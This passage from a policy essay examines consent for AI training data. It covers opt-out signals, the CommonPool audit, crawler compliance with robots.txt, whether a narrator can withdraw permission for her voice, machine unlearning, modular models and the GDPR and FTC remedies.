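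| Opt-out registry | Whoever registers a work | Developers who choose to consult it | When a copy of the work has a different address |

Most of these signals end at training. A trained model has no captions, metadata or watermarks that a customer could check. Unless the developer has already removed the refused items or written the limits into the model's licence, the deployer gets no sign that anybody refused.

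### The audit of CommonPool

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) searched for these signals in CommonPool, a public dataset for training models on pictures and text. Users had downloaded it over two million times by July 2025. Its compilers took 12.8 billion captions, each with the web address of its picture, from an archive of web pages called Common Crawl. The dataset doesn't include the pictures, so anyone who wants to train on them runs a program that fetches each one from its address. This means the user does the copying and has to check the terms. Lee and colleagues worry that users assume the compilers have already dealt with consent.

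The audit covered two samples of CommonPool with English captions, with 4.8 million and 47.7 million pictures still available. Lee and colleagues searched the captions for copyright notices such as "©", used text-recognition software to find the same notices inside the pictures, and checked the copyright field in the metadata. They also checked 955 random pictures by hand for watermarks. Two people classified the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most pictures, about 45% of the total, and the team collected those domains' robots.txt files.

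| Signal | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Copyright notice in the caption | 0.21% of the larger sample |
| Copyright notice inside the picture | 0.08% |
| Copyright field in the metadata | 2.28% |
| At least one of these three | 2.55% |
| Watermark | 11% of the pictures labelled by hand |
| Terms of service that prohibit scraping | 60% of pictures from the top 50 domains |
| robots.txt that fully bars GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler | 48% of pictures from those domains with a readable file |

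If the rest of CommonPool is similar, about 122 million of its English-language pictures have some copyright notice or claim. Few pictures have more than one of these marks. In the smaller sample, the counts for the caption, picture and metadata add up to 123,843 but cover 123,096 different pictures, so at most 747 were marked in more than one place, only about twice as many as chance would produce. A developer who checked only captions would have found fewer than one in ten of the marked pictures.

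None of these figures measures how many people refused AI training. A copyright notice asserts ownership, and the owner may not mind training. Most of the terms that prohibit scraping don't mention AI, and only 3% of the pictures came from domains that explicitly ban both scraping and AI use. The auditors often couldn't find the relevant terms. Nearly half of the pictures from the top 50 domains were on hosting services or delivery networks such as Amazon's, whose terms may have nothing to do with the website that displays the picture. CommonPool records the picture's address but not the page's, so nobody can look up what the page's owner wrote. Lee and colleagues recommend adding the page address, which would be easy to do when compiling a dataset.

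Watermarks are harder to deal with. One detector was right 97% of the time on standard test pictures, but on CommonPool more than half of the watermarks it reported weren't there, and it missed nearly half of the real ones. Detectors tended to mistake any lettering for a watermark. LAION-5B, an earlier dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, includes a watermark score for every picture. Lee and colleagues checked 1,308 of its pictures by hand and found that the usual cut-off missed about half of the watermarks. Better image models will probably reduce these errors, but a watermark doesn't specify what its owner would allow.

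Robots.txt refusals fail because site operators mostly bar particular companies' crawlers. Among pictures from sites with a rule for crawlers in general, only 3.9% came from sites that barred them completely. The program that downloads CommonPool's pictures doesn't use any of those companies' names by default, so a rule against GPTBot doesn't stop somebody else from training on the same picture. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) found in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that the program obeys a refusal attached to an individual picture but ignores the site's robots.txt, so an operator would have to tag every picture on the site.

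A site's refusal can also come too late. Many of CommonPool's pictures come from sites that now bar Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the operators refused after it had already copied their pages. CommonPool's list of addresses still sends people to those sites.

### The rise in refusals since 2023

Refusals were rare until recently. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites behind several large text collections used for training. According to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026), robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the tokens (words or parts of words) in those collections in April 2023 and more than 5% by April 2024. Among the most actively maintained domains, they covered more than a quarter.

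Operators often expressed these refusals badly. Of the sites that barred any of the AI organisations studied, 91.5% barred OpenAI and 83.4% barred Common Crawl, but many left out Google, Meta and the smaller developer Cohere. Operators more likely left out Cohere because they had never heard of its crawler than because they trusted the company. Some barred crawlers that the crawlers' supposed owners didn't recognise, and others had terms of service that contradicted their robots.txt. Operators still make similar mistakes. Southern (2026), in *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds*, reports that some put crawler rules in llms.txt, a newer file that can't enforce them.

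The initial surge has since slowed, according to research that *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews, and a small but growing number of sites invite AI crawlers. The most recent count is AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), which checked the 10,000 most popular websites on 25 November. Of the 6,368 whose robots.txt it could read, 16.8% barred GPTBot and 17.8% barred Common Crawl, but only 6.7% barred the crawler that OpenAI uses for search. Many operators evidently object more to training than to appearing in search results. AnswerIndex counted websites, whereas Longpre and colleagues counted text, so comparing their figures doesn't show whether refusals have risen or fallen.

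AnswerIndex first put the figure for GPTBot at 25.2%, but corrected it after publication because it had included sites that blocked its program from reading their robots.txt. Under the technical standard, a crawler treats such a site as having no restrictions, so an operator who blocks crawlers from everything, including robots.txt, has not formally refused them access to any of the site.

People may object to AI crawlers even when the site that hosts their work doesn't block them. Liu, Savage and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found that many wanted tools like robots.txt but didn't know about them or couldn't change the file on the site that showed their work. Sites that block crawlers can also lose visitors. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reports that researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers lost about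 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers.

### Whether crawlers obey

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers complied with robots.txt on a busy website at their own university, Duke. In early 2025 they installed a series of increasingly strict robots.txt files, each for two weeks. The strictest disallowed most crawlers from the whole site, so a compliant crawler would request only the robots.txt file itself. Kim and colleagues measured the share of each crawler's requests that were for that file.

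| Crawler | Company | Compliance with a complete ban | Had the company promised to obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% | Yes |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | Yes |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20% | No |
| Applebot | Apple | 4% | Yes |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% | No |

GPTBot complied less with a more complicated rule. When the file allowed crawlers into one section and banned them from the rest, only 31% of its requests stayed within the limits, compared with all of ClaudeBot's. During the complete ban, 15 of the 47 crawlers never checked the file. The data come from one website, and some of the violations may have come from impostors using a well-known crawler's name. But the figures leave out crawlers that hide their identity, which probably comply least.

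TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* suggests that compliance has worsened. The share of AI bots' requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday gives TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 as 30%. But TollBit sells tools for controlling and charging these bots, so it benefits if publishers are alarmed. It also counts every visit to a forbidden page as a bypass, including visits by page fetchers, which open a page because a chatbot's user has just asked about something. OpenAI and Perplexity say that robots.txt may not apply to their fetchers because a person has requested the page, whereas Anthropic says its fetcher obeys it. Because TollBit's figures include these visits, they are poor evidence about training, and the Duke experiment is a better guide even though it is older.

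Some operators no longer rely on crawlers to obey robots.txt. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, can block any crawler it recognises before it reaches the page, even one that ignores the file. Since 15 September 2026, it has by default blocked training crawlers from pages with advertisements on sites new to its service.

### One signal for every developer

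Website operators may soon be able to refuse AI training without naming each crawler. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a shared signal drafted by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley. An operator adds a few lines to robots.txt under a special name that stands for AI training, and can exempt parts of the site. The signal isn't in use yet. According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), Microsoft will obey it from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to follow early that year. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Anthropic has started work on it but hasn't given a date.

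Earlier refusals don't carry over automatically. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, notes that even a rule against all crawlers doesn't count as the new signal. OpenAI will keep obeying rules that name its own crawlers. But Microsoft will stop treating its old tags as a refusal on 1 March 2027, so an operator who used them and misses the news will lose their earlier refusal.

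Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the organisation that develops technical standards for the internet. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks it could become the standard anyway if the four companies adopt it. The IETF's own working group has postponed its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, and the IETF's minutes from March 2026 record that the group had dropped many contentious terms and made little progress between meetings. The website-testing company Lumar lists new versions of the group's two main drafts from August and September, neither of which has gone to the IETF's leadership for approval. Cooper reports that the group has largely settled what "AI training" and "search" mean but still disagrees about AI systems that read a page to answer a question.

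Not everyone wants stronger signals. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that automated access to public information is a central benefit of an open internet. Archives and search engines depend on it. This is a good argument against blocking every crawler, but a much weaker one against a signal that covers only training.

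Even a finished standard would have limits. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the August version of one of the working group's drafts, states that it doesn't ensure that anyone follows a preference. In Europe, developers are under some pressure to follow preferences, because most of the largest have signed a voluntary EU code that commits them to respect such signals. The draft also defines training as changing a model that generates synthetic content, so a refusal of training wouldn't cover a facial recognition system like Clearview's, which needn't generate anything.

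The vocabulary offers only yes or no for each category of use. A narrator who put samples of her work on her website could refuse training altogether, but she couldn't use the signal to allow use in audiobooks but not in politics. Keller and Thomson leave such conditions to future extensions or to separate agreements.

### Passing conditions along by licence

Licences could pass the narrator's speech clause, which allows products that speak but excludes politics and advertising, along the chain. The dataset firm would list her exclusions next to her speaker number. The developer would check the list before training and copy the exclusions into the model's licence, and the adapting firm would do the same for the app company. There is a precedent in the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose first public version, in 2022, had a licence that banned certain uses and required anyone who passed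 on the model to impose the same bans. However, the developers chose those bans without involving the people whose pictures trained the model.

Keeping such a list of origins is ordinary clerical work. Broadcasters record every piece of music they play so that composers get paid, and a speech dataset with a thousand narrators is small by comparison. But the list doesn't make anyone comply. A contract normally binds only the parties to it, so if the adapting firm leaves out the exclusions, the app company hasn't agreed to them. The narrator would have to ask the voice company to complain to the dataset firm, which would have to complain to the developer, and each might prefer to keep its customer. In many legal systems, the companies could instead write contracts that she could enforce herself.

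Companies have little reason to offer this, since a dataset without restrictions sells to more customers. Those responsible for most of the failures on the web also have little reason to prevent them. CommonPool's compilers could have recorded page addresses, and whoever downloads its pictures could check robots.txt first. Skipping these steps saves them effort but harms the operators and artists. A common standard will help developers who already want to obey, but others need a reason to, such as a fine or a customer who refuses to buy a model without records of where its data came from.

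### A photograph posted by a friend

Suppose Tom photographs his friend Nadia at a party and posts the picture on a public photo-sharing site. The site's operator writes the robots.txt file and the terms of service. Tom decides whether to post the picture and whether to put his name in the copyright field. Nadia makes none of these decisions and may not know the picture exists.

If the operator allows training, a developer can obey every signal and still use her face without her permission. If the operator refuses, the picture stays out of the training data, but perhaps only until a developer pays, because the operator may be refusing in the hope of selling access. Keller and Thomson acknowledge that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server, and that it may represent the operator's own wishes or someone else's. Lee and colleagues couldn't measure this problem in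 their CommonPool audit because they had to treat whoever put a picture on a page as its owner.

An opt-out registry would let Nadia refuse without going through Tom or the site. Lee and colleagues mention a registry run by the company Spawning, but object that opting out doesn't help people who don't know that scraping happens. Nadia would also have to find the picture and show that she is the woman in it. If she did, her refusal would override anyone else's permission under the IETF draft's rule for conflicting preferences. But if the registry identified pictures by their web addresses, she would have to start again whenever somebody reposted the photograph.

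Better records wouldn't solve this. A perfect record of the picture's origin would lead back to Tom's phone, with the correct date and place. It wouldn't show whether Nadia agreed, because nobody asked her. A company could try to find her by matching her face against a database, but it would then have to identify everyone in every photograph, including people who object to being identified.

Tom could have asked her at the party, and a signal could then have carried her answer to every later company. Her case therefore doesn't show that consent is impossible, but it does show that consent has to begin with asking the right person. Nobody is going to ask the people in the billions of photographs already online. A developer that wants to respect those people can leave out pictures with recognisable faces, or blur the faces before training, and accept a somewhat worse model.

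## Whether permission can expire or be withdrawn

Suppose the voice company asked the narrator properly, she agreed, and every firm in the chain kept to her terms. Four years later she hears her own voice reading a thriller, hates it and wants it to stop. Pistilli and Trevelin think she can't meaningfully withdraw her permission, because the model has already learned from her recordings. But that counts against her original consent only if consent has to be revocable, and some valid permissions can't be withdrawn.

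### Whether consent has to be revocable

In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty asks why people can take back consent whenever they like when they can't do the same with a promise. In one example, Alfred asks a friend to pierce his ear but loses his nerve on the day. The friend mustn't go ahead, even knowing that Alfred will later say it would have been fine. Dougherty doesn't think autonomy explains why Alfred can withdraw his consent, because someone held to an earlier decision is still living by a decision they made.

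Dougherty thinks people can withdraw consent because they are better off under a rule that lets them change their minds. They learn things after they agree, and they sometimes make foolish offers. A man in love might tell his boyfriend he can enter his home at any time, for example, shortly before the two become enemies. The rule is also easy to follow, since someone about to pierce another person's ear can ask whether they still agree. Binding contracts are an exception, so a landlord can't evict a tenant on a whim. Dougherty thinks it makes sense to hold people to such terms when the other side relies heavily on them and the person who agreed has little to lose.

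A speech developer could claim this exception, because it spent money on training in the belief that the permission would last. The point about asking also favours the developer, which has a signed licence on file but can learn of the narrator's change of mind only through two other firms. But she has a great deal to lose, and that seems a good enough reason to let her withdraw. It would be a weaker reason if the model had learned only general English pronunciation from her.

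Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, defends a stricter rule for consent involving the body, which is that a person can always withdraw it. A woman on a canyon swing had told her boyfriend to push her off the cliff if she couldn't bring herself to jump. When the time came she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun argues that he still wronged her. The power to consent exists partly to protect people's bodily integrity, which Sun describes as the point where a person's own experience meets the rest of the world. No one has the authority to deny their own future self that protection.

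Sun and Dougherty disagree about a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks the surgeon may plausibly carry on, because pain has disturbed the patient's judgement. Sun thinks pain and fear are legitimate reasons for revoking consent, but doesn't extend this to property, where someone who gives away a coat can't normally demand it back.

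Sun's argument doesn't apply to a cloned voice, because the model never touches the narrator. But the model speaks as her, which a coat can't do. Dougherty's example of a tattoo is more useful. A woman asks for a fashionable design that she will one day regret. The tattooist may still give it to her if she will enjoy it for long enough, although her older self will be stuck with it. Her permission is valid even though nobody can undo its effects, as with an appendix operation. By the same reasoning, the developer did nothing wrong by training on the narrator's recordings while she agreed to it. But unlike a finished tattoo, the model keeps producing new sentences in her voice. Each one is a new act, and her old permission doesn't obviously cover it once she has said no.

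American and European law differ on whether people can withdraw consent. Adams Drafting's *Irrevocably Consents* quotes a court ruling that, under American common law, consent can become irrevocable when a person gives it in a legally binding agreement. Article 7 of the GDPR (*Conditions for consent*) lets people withdraw at any time and requires companies to tell them so before they agree. Any part of a written declaration that infringes the regulation isn't binding, so a company relying on the narrator's consent would gain nothing by having her sign away the right to withdraw.

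It is less clear what happens when a company offers the right to withdraw consent but can't honour it. In *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised*, Nicosia describes an employee who let her company use her photograph in its marketing and later changed her mind. The company removed the picture from its online channels within 24 hours, but thousands of printed brochures had already gone out internationally. Nicosia doubts that such consent is valid if the company knew from the start that withdrawal would achieve little. No European regulator has ruled on the question. Nicosia advises companies either to explain the limits before anyone signs or to rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, so that they don't promise something they can't deliver.

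In the brochure example, an explanation seems enough. An employee who is told "we can't get the printed copies back" knows what she is agreeing to, just as the woman getting a tattoo does. Relying on legitimate interests instead would be a strange way to respect her, since the company could then print her picture without asking. The company could also have printed 500 brochures at a time, so that a withdrawal would have stopped most of them. Similarly, a developer decides before training begins how hard withdrawal will be.

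### What a withdrawal might stop

The narrator may want any of four things when she withdraws, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

| What might stop | Who could stop it | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New collection of her speech | The voice company | Almost none |
| Further training on her recordings | The dataset firm and the developer | Telling both firms and finding every copy |
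| Use of the trained model | The developer, the adapting firm and the app company | Her recordings have already shaped the model, and other customers depend on it |
| Circulation of finished audiobooks | The app company, for files on its own servers | Listeners and other websites have copies |

Critics who call withdrawal impossible usually mean the last two rows. The first two are clerical, so a company would have no technical excuse for failing at them. If the reasoning in the telephone directory cases extends to AI, she could start the whole process by telling any one of the companies that rely on her consent that she is withdrawing it.

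Under the GDPR, the training remains lawful after she withdraws consent. Her legal position in the third row depends on a technical question, which is whether the model still contains personal data about her. If it does, running it is further processing, and each company that relied on her consent must stop unless another legal ground already applied. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR doesn't restrict it.

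Finished audiobooks are more like the brochures. Under Article 17(2) of the GDPR, a company that must erase data it has made public has to take reasonable steps to notify others who are using the data. Nicosia points out that this duty covers only what the company can realistically do. A listener who bought a book last year will probably keep it. That seems fair, provided the app stops selling new copies.

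### What biobanks let donors take back

Medical researchers faced this problem well before AI companies did. In *Ethical aspects of human biobanks*, Budimir, Polašek and colleagues (2011) reviewed 154 articles and found that most authors supported a right to withdraw but had reached no consensus on what exactly a donor can withdraw, or at which point in a study.

Withdrawing permission is difficult partly because data are much harder to recall than the samples they come from. A biobank can destroy a tube of blood, although *The evolution of withdrawal* notes some uncertainty about whether it must do so or may leave the tube in the freezer. But researchers copy data, share them and merge them into summaries in which nobody can isolate one donor's contribution.

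A COVID-19 biobank in Dublin let donors choose how fully to withdraw. According to its *Study protocol for the St James's Hospital, Tallaght University Hospital, Trinity College*, a donor who chooses "no further access" gives no more samples, but researchers keep what they have. If the donor chooses "no further use", the biobank also destroys their samples, deletes their data and asks other researchers to destroy whatever they haven't used. Results from completed analyses stay in use either way.

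Some donors can't withdraw at all. If a donor asks to withdraw, *Guidelines for Biobanking of Bone Marrow Adipose Tissue and Related Cell Types* recommends destroying identifiable samples and data that researchers haven't already used, except where nobody can link a sample to its donor any more. Removing that link protects privacy but makes withdrawal harder. If the voice company deleted the list that matches speaker numbers to names, for example, the dataset firm would have no simple way to find the narrator's recordings when she asked for them back.

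AI companies could immediately copy the Dublin menu for the first two rows of the table. They would also like to copy the rule about results by treating a trained model as a completed analysis. That comparison is reasonable for a model that has learned general facts about speech, but not for a model of her voice. Knowing the average blood pressure of 5,000 patients doesn't let anyone draw more blood from one of them, whereas a model of her voice can keep producing her speech after she has stopped supplying it. She therefore needs an option that a blood donor doesn't, "no further speech in my voice".

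### Expiry dates

Most people don't remember what they agreed to, which makes a right to withdraw less useful to them. In *Click Here to Consent Forever* (2016), the law professor Bart Custers proposed that consent should have an expiry date. People usually consent once, when they register, and companies rarely ask again, so the permission can remain in force after their preferences change. Custers offered the idea to start a discussion, not as a finished scheme.

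The main advantage of an expiry date is that permission eventually ends if people do nothing. *The role of consent in an algorithmic society*, by Custers, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, explains that companies know people tend to accept default settings, and that some make the most intrusive setting the default.

Sun gives another reason for short permissions, though not with expiry dates in mind. A woman can know everything about a dress and still be badly placed to promise to wear it, unaltered, to a gala in a year, because her body or taste may change. The narrator may find it just as hard to predict her own future. In ten years she might be famous, have left the profession or be running for parliament. A three-year permission requires much less foresight.

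Expiry dates lead to more requests. A narrator with one contract can manage a letter every three years, but someone with eighty apps would get about 27 renewal requests a year and would soon click through them. Expiry dates therefore suit permissions that are few and important. Knodel and colleagues list managing consent over time among the things a messaging service must consider before it can obtain meaningful consent to an AI assistant. A yearly reminder might be enough in that case.

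An expiry date is also easier for a developer than a sudden withdrawal, because the developer can plan for it. If a licence lasts three years and the developer replaces its model every year, the licence could allow training on the recordings for the first two years and use of the resulting models until the end of the third. Every model trained on the recordings would be out of service by the time the permission ran out, so the developer would never have to remove anything from a model. This only works if the developer switches off its old models and hasn't published them for anyone to download.

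### Retraining on part of the data

When someone withdraws unexpectedly, the sure way to remove her influence is to delete her data and retrain the model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) presents a version that takes less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The system then combines the models' answers, for instance by a vote. If someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained her data.

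The developer can also reduce retraining within each shard by adding the data in slices and saving a copy of the model before each new slice. To remove a record, it returns to the copy saved just before that record's slice was added and retrains from there without the record. Unlearning by retraining is called exact because the resulting model was never trained on the deleted record.

Take a dataset of 1,000,000 records in 20 equal shards, and ignore the slices. One deletion means retraining on a single shard of about 50,000 records, a twentieth of the work. The saving shrinks quickly as people withdraw. If deletions fall at random, each one has a 19 in 20 chance of missing any particular shard. The chance that 50 deletions all miss it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. The average number of shards that need retraining is therefore

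20(1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 18.5

which is nearly all of them. The developer can also choose whether to act on each request at once or save them up.

| How the developer handles 50 deletions | Records it trains on again |
|---|---|
| One big model, retrained after every deletion | About 50 million |
| One big model, retrained once at the end | About 1 million |
| 20 shards, retrained after every deletion | About 2.5 million |
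| 20 shards, retrained once at the end | About 923,000 |

So sharding avoids a lot of retraining for a developer that acts promptly, but hardly any for one that waits until it has 50 requests. With 1,000 shards, the same 50 deletions would mean retraining on only about 49,000 records, but each model would learn from just 1,000 records and would probably perform poorly. In experiments by Bourtoule and colleagues, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for pictures of house numbers. For ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of pictures, it was only 1.36 times faster.

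Deletions don't have to be spread randomly across the shards, however. The narrator's ten hours make 3,600 clips of ten seconds each. If the developer kept each speaker's clips in one shard, it would have to retrain only one model when she left, rather than all 20 if her clips were scattered. It could also put recordings whose licences expire in the same month into the same shard. Both steps take little effort if the developer takes them before training.

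SISA works poorly for large generative models. Twenty models can vote on a label such as "cat", but they can't easily vote on a sentence of speech, and running 20 large models costs far more than running one. The adapting firm's version also needs rebuilding whenever the developer retrains, because it began as a copy of the old model. Since full retraining is expensive too, developers of the largest systems look for something quicker.

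### Unlearning without retraining

The quicker methods, known as approximate unlearning, adjust a finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen certain data. One of them runs training in reverse on the unwanted records, which makes the model worse at reproducing them, while training normally on other data to preserve its general abilities. These methods come with no general guarantee that the influence of the unwanted data is gone.

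A developer can also leave the model unchanged and block some of its outputs. For example, a filter might refuse every request that mentions the narrator by name. Cooper and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), warn policymakers not to confuse suppressing outputs with removing data, and argue that neither achieves the other. The model still contains everything it learned from her, so anyone who obtains it without the filter can use what it learned. But removing her recordings doesn't guarantee that the model will never sound like her. It may have learned from a narrator with a similar voice, and many speech models can imitate a voice they weren't trained on from a short sample that the user supplies.

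Which of these she should ask for depends on why she is leaving. If she can't bear to hear herself reading thrillers, reliably blocking her voice helps more than removing her recordings. If she doesn't want to help build a product that replaces narrators, only retraining or successful unlearning would help.

Tests of approximate unlearning in language models have been discouraging. A common test is whether the model still answers questions about the material it should have forgotten. In work presented in 2025, Zhang and colleagues took models that seemed to pass and compressed them by storing their numbers less precisely, as is routinely done to run models on cheaper computers. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% afterwards, probably because these methods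 change the model's numbers only slightly and rounding removes the change.

Hu and colleagues, also in work presented in 2025, recovered forgotten material another way, by giving unlearned models a little further training on loosely related public text. General encyclopaedia-style information about Harry Potter was enough to make one model reproduce passages from the books that it was supposed to have unlearned. In both studies, the unlearning had mostly hidden the material. The results concern text and the methods of that time, so they don't rule out a better method. But a developer that claims to have unlearned someone's data should have to test for this kind of recovery before anyone believes the claim.

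The EDPB gives unlearning a modest role in Opinion 28/2024. Among the extra measures a company might take to protect people, it suggests letting them report that a model has memorised or repeated their data, so that the company can reproduce the problem and assess unlearning techniques that might fix it. This is sensible for a stray telephone number, but it depends on the person noticing the problem, and the narrator would notice only by chance.

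### A module that can be taken out

Data are easier to remove from a model that keeps each owner's contribution separate from the start. FlexOlmo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators released in 2025, is made of modules called experts. Every data owner starts with the same expert, trained on public text. Each owner then trains another expert on its own data and computers, keeping the public expert fixed alongside it so that the two will work together. The owner shares the finished expert but never the data. A component called the router selects which experts process each piece of text. If an owner withdraws, the operator can remove that owner's expert without retraining the rest.

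Shi and colleagues (*FlexOlmo*, 2025) tested versions of the system with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Adding the owners' experts improved on the public model by 41% on average, and the combination beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by about 10%. It also did better than a standard model of the same type trained on all the data together with the same amount of computing. Removability therefore didn't reduce performance in these tests, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes developers will offer it.

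The private datasets, however, were stand-ins assembled for the research, not collections from real owners. Data used to train the public expert can't be withdrawn. An expert can also reveal some of the text it learned from, and an owner who has already shared one can't be sure that every copy has been deleted. Most importantly for consent, only the owner of a dataset can withdraw it. If the narrator's dataset firm trained an expert on a thousand voices, the firm could withdraw the whole expert, but she couldn't remove her own voice from it. She would have to persuade the firm to withdraw the expert or retrain it without her, though retraining one expert is a much smaller job than retraining the whole model.

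FlexOlmo handles text, but the same idea suits a single voice well. The audiobook clause allows the adapting firm to add the narrator's voice last. If the firm did so and kept that addition in a separate file, it could end her participation by deleting the file. The app would need a new narrator, but the general model would not change.

### When a model contains personal data

If nobody has removed the narrator's influence from the model, her rights under the GDPR depend on whether the model contains personal data. The EDPB thinks it may, because people may be able to extract information about her from the numbers that make up the model, even though it contains no clip of her speech.

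Some models can't be anonymous because of what they are designed to do. The EDPB gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic that person's voice, which closely matches the narrator's case. If the companies relied on her consent for such a model, withdrawing that consent should end the model's use as well as the collection of her speech.

For a model not designed to reproduce its training data, regulators decide case by case. The developer has to show that, for every person in the training data, there is only an insignificant chance that someone will extract their personal data directly from the model or that the model will reveal it in answer to a query, whether or not the user wanted it. Regulators consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the time and money required and the technology available.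 They may expect tougher testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can reach.

Output filters may not be enough to pass this test. The EDPB says a filter may make personal data less likely to appear in answers but may do nothing to stop somebody with access to the model itself from extracting the data directly. The compression experiment raises a similar difficulty for approximate unlearning. People routinely compress models they download, so it is hard to deny that compression is a means reasonably likely to be used. A developer's own tests are also limited evidence because, in the EDPB's view, resisting today's well-known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks. If a regulator can't confirm that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

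A general speech model that learned from a thousand narrators and offers a few invented voices may or may not count as anonymous under the GDPR. If one of those voices occasionally sounds enough like a narrator that her friends would recognise her, the model probably isn't anonymous. If no realistic effort can recover anything about her from the model, it is anonymous, and withdrawing her consent under the GDPR gives her no control over it.

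The answer may also differ from one company to another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft released for consultation in July, would replace the older guidance behind the 2024 opinion. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that under the draft the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. As under the Council's proposed article on pseudonymisation, a firm that can't identify the narrator might then claim to hold no personal data about her. That would weaken her ability to withdraw permission, because the firms furthest from her are the ones that use the voice. The member states' negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus would leave the underlying test in place, since White reports that it keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal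 data.

### Orders to delete a model

In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photographs. According to the FTC, the company had told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photographs unless they switched it on, but for most users it was already on and they couldn't turn it off. The company had also promised to delete the photographs of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. It had used faces from users' photographs to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses.

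The FTC required Everalbum to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. More unusually, it also required the company to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The order, which became final in May 2021, shows that a regulator can make a company give up a model even if retraining is expensive. It is weaker evidence about withdrawal from a fair agreement, because the FTC's case was about deception. The company also settled, so no court tested the remedy. Everalbum ran the app, kept the photographs and trained the models itself, whereas the narrator's developer and app company could each argue that the broken promise was someone else's.

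European regulators can order a company to delete a dataset or a model after unlawful training, but the order must be proportionate. The EDPB lists several factors, including the seriousness of the infringement, the risks to people, the amount of data and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It says regulators may also consider whether the developer can fix the problem by retraining. Regulators can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it, and the developer may also have to notify the companies that use its model. But these powers apply when a company has broken the law. If the narrator's recordings went into the model lawfully and she withdraws her permission later, a regulator can act only if someone continues to process her data without a legal ground.

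If regulators consider feasibility when deciding whether to order a developer to remove a speaker's recordings, they may reward poor record-keeping. A developer that kept each speaker's recordings together can remove them cheaply, so an order against it is easy to justify. One that mixed all the recordings together and discarded its records can argue that removal would ruin it financially. Regulators could avoid rewarding the second developer by asking what removal would have cost if it had planned for withdrawal.

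When one organisation deletes a dataset, others may still hold copies. In 2019, Microsoft and Duke University each took down a well-known collection of pictures of people after public criticism. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about ten million web images of roughly 100,000 people, and Duke's DukeMTMC came from cameras that filmed people walking across its campus. For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or an older one. They found that researchers went on using both withdrawn datasets, through copies that others had kept and through new datasets derived from them. Models trained on the pictures also remained available.

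Many of those researchers may not have known about the withdrawal, since taking down a web page doesn't notify anyone. Peng and colleagues recommend that the people who compile, distribute and use datasets keep looking after them for as long as they are in use. A dataset firm that licenses recordings to named customers can do this easily, because it can write to each of them and its contracts can require them to delete the files. Duke had no list of everyone who had obtained the data from someone else's copy. The narrator's chance of getting her voice back therefore depends heavily on whether anyone will be allowed to download the recordings or the model, which she could ask about before she signs.
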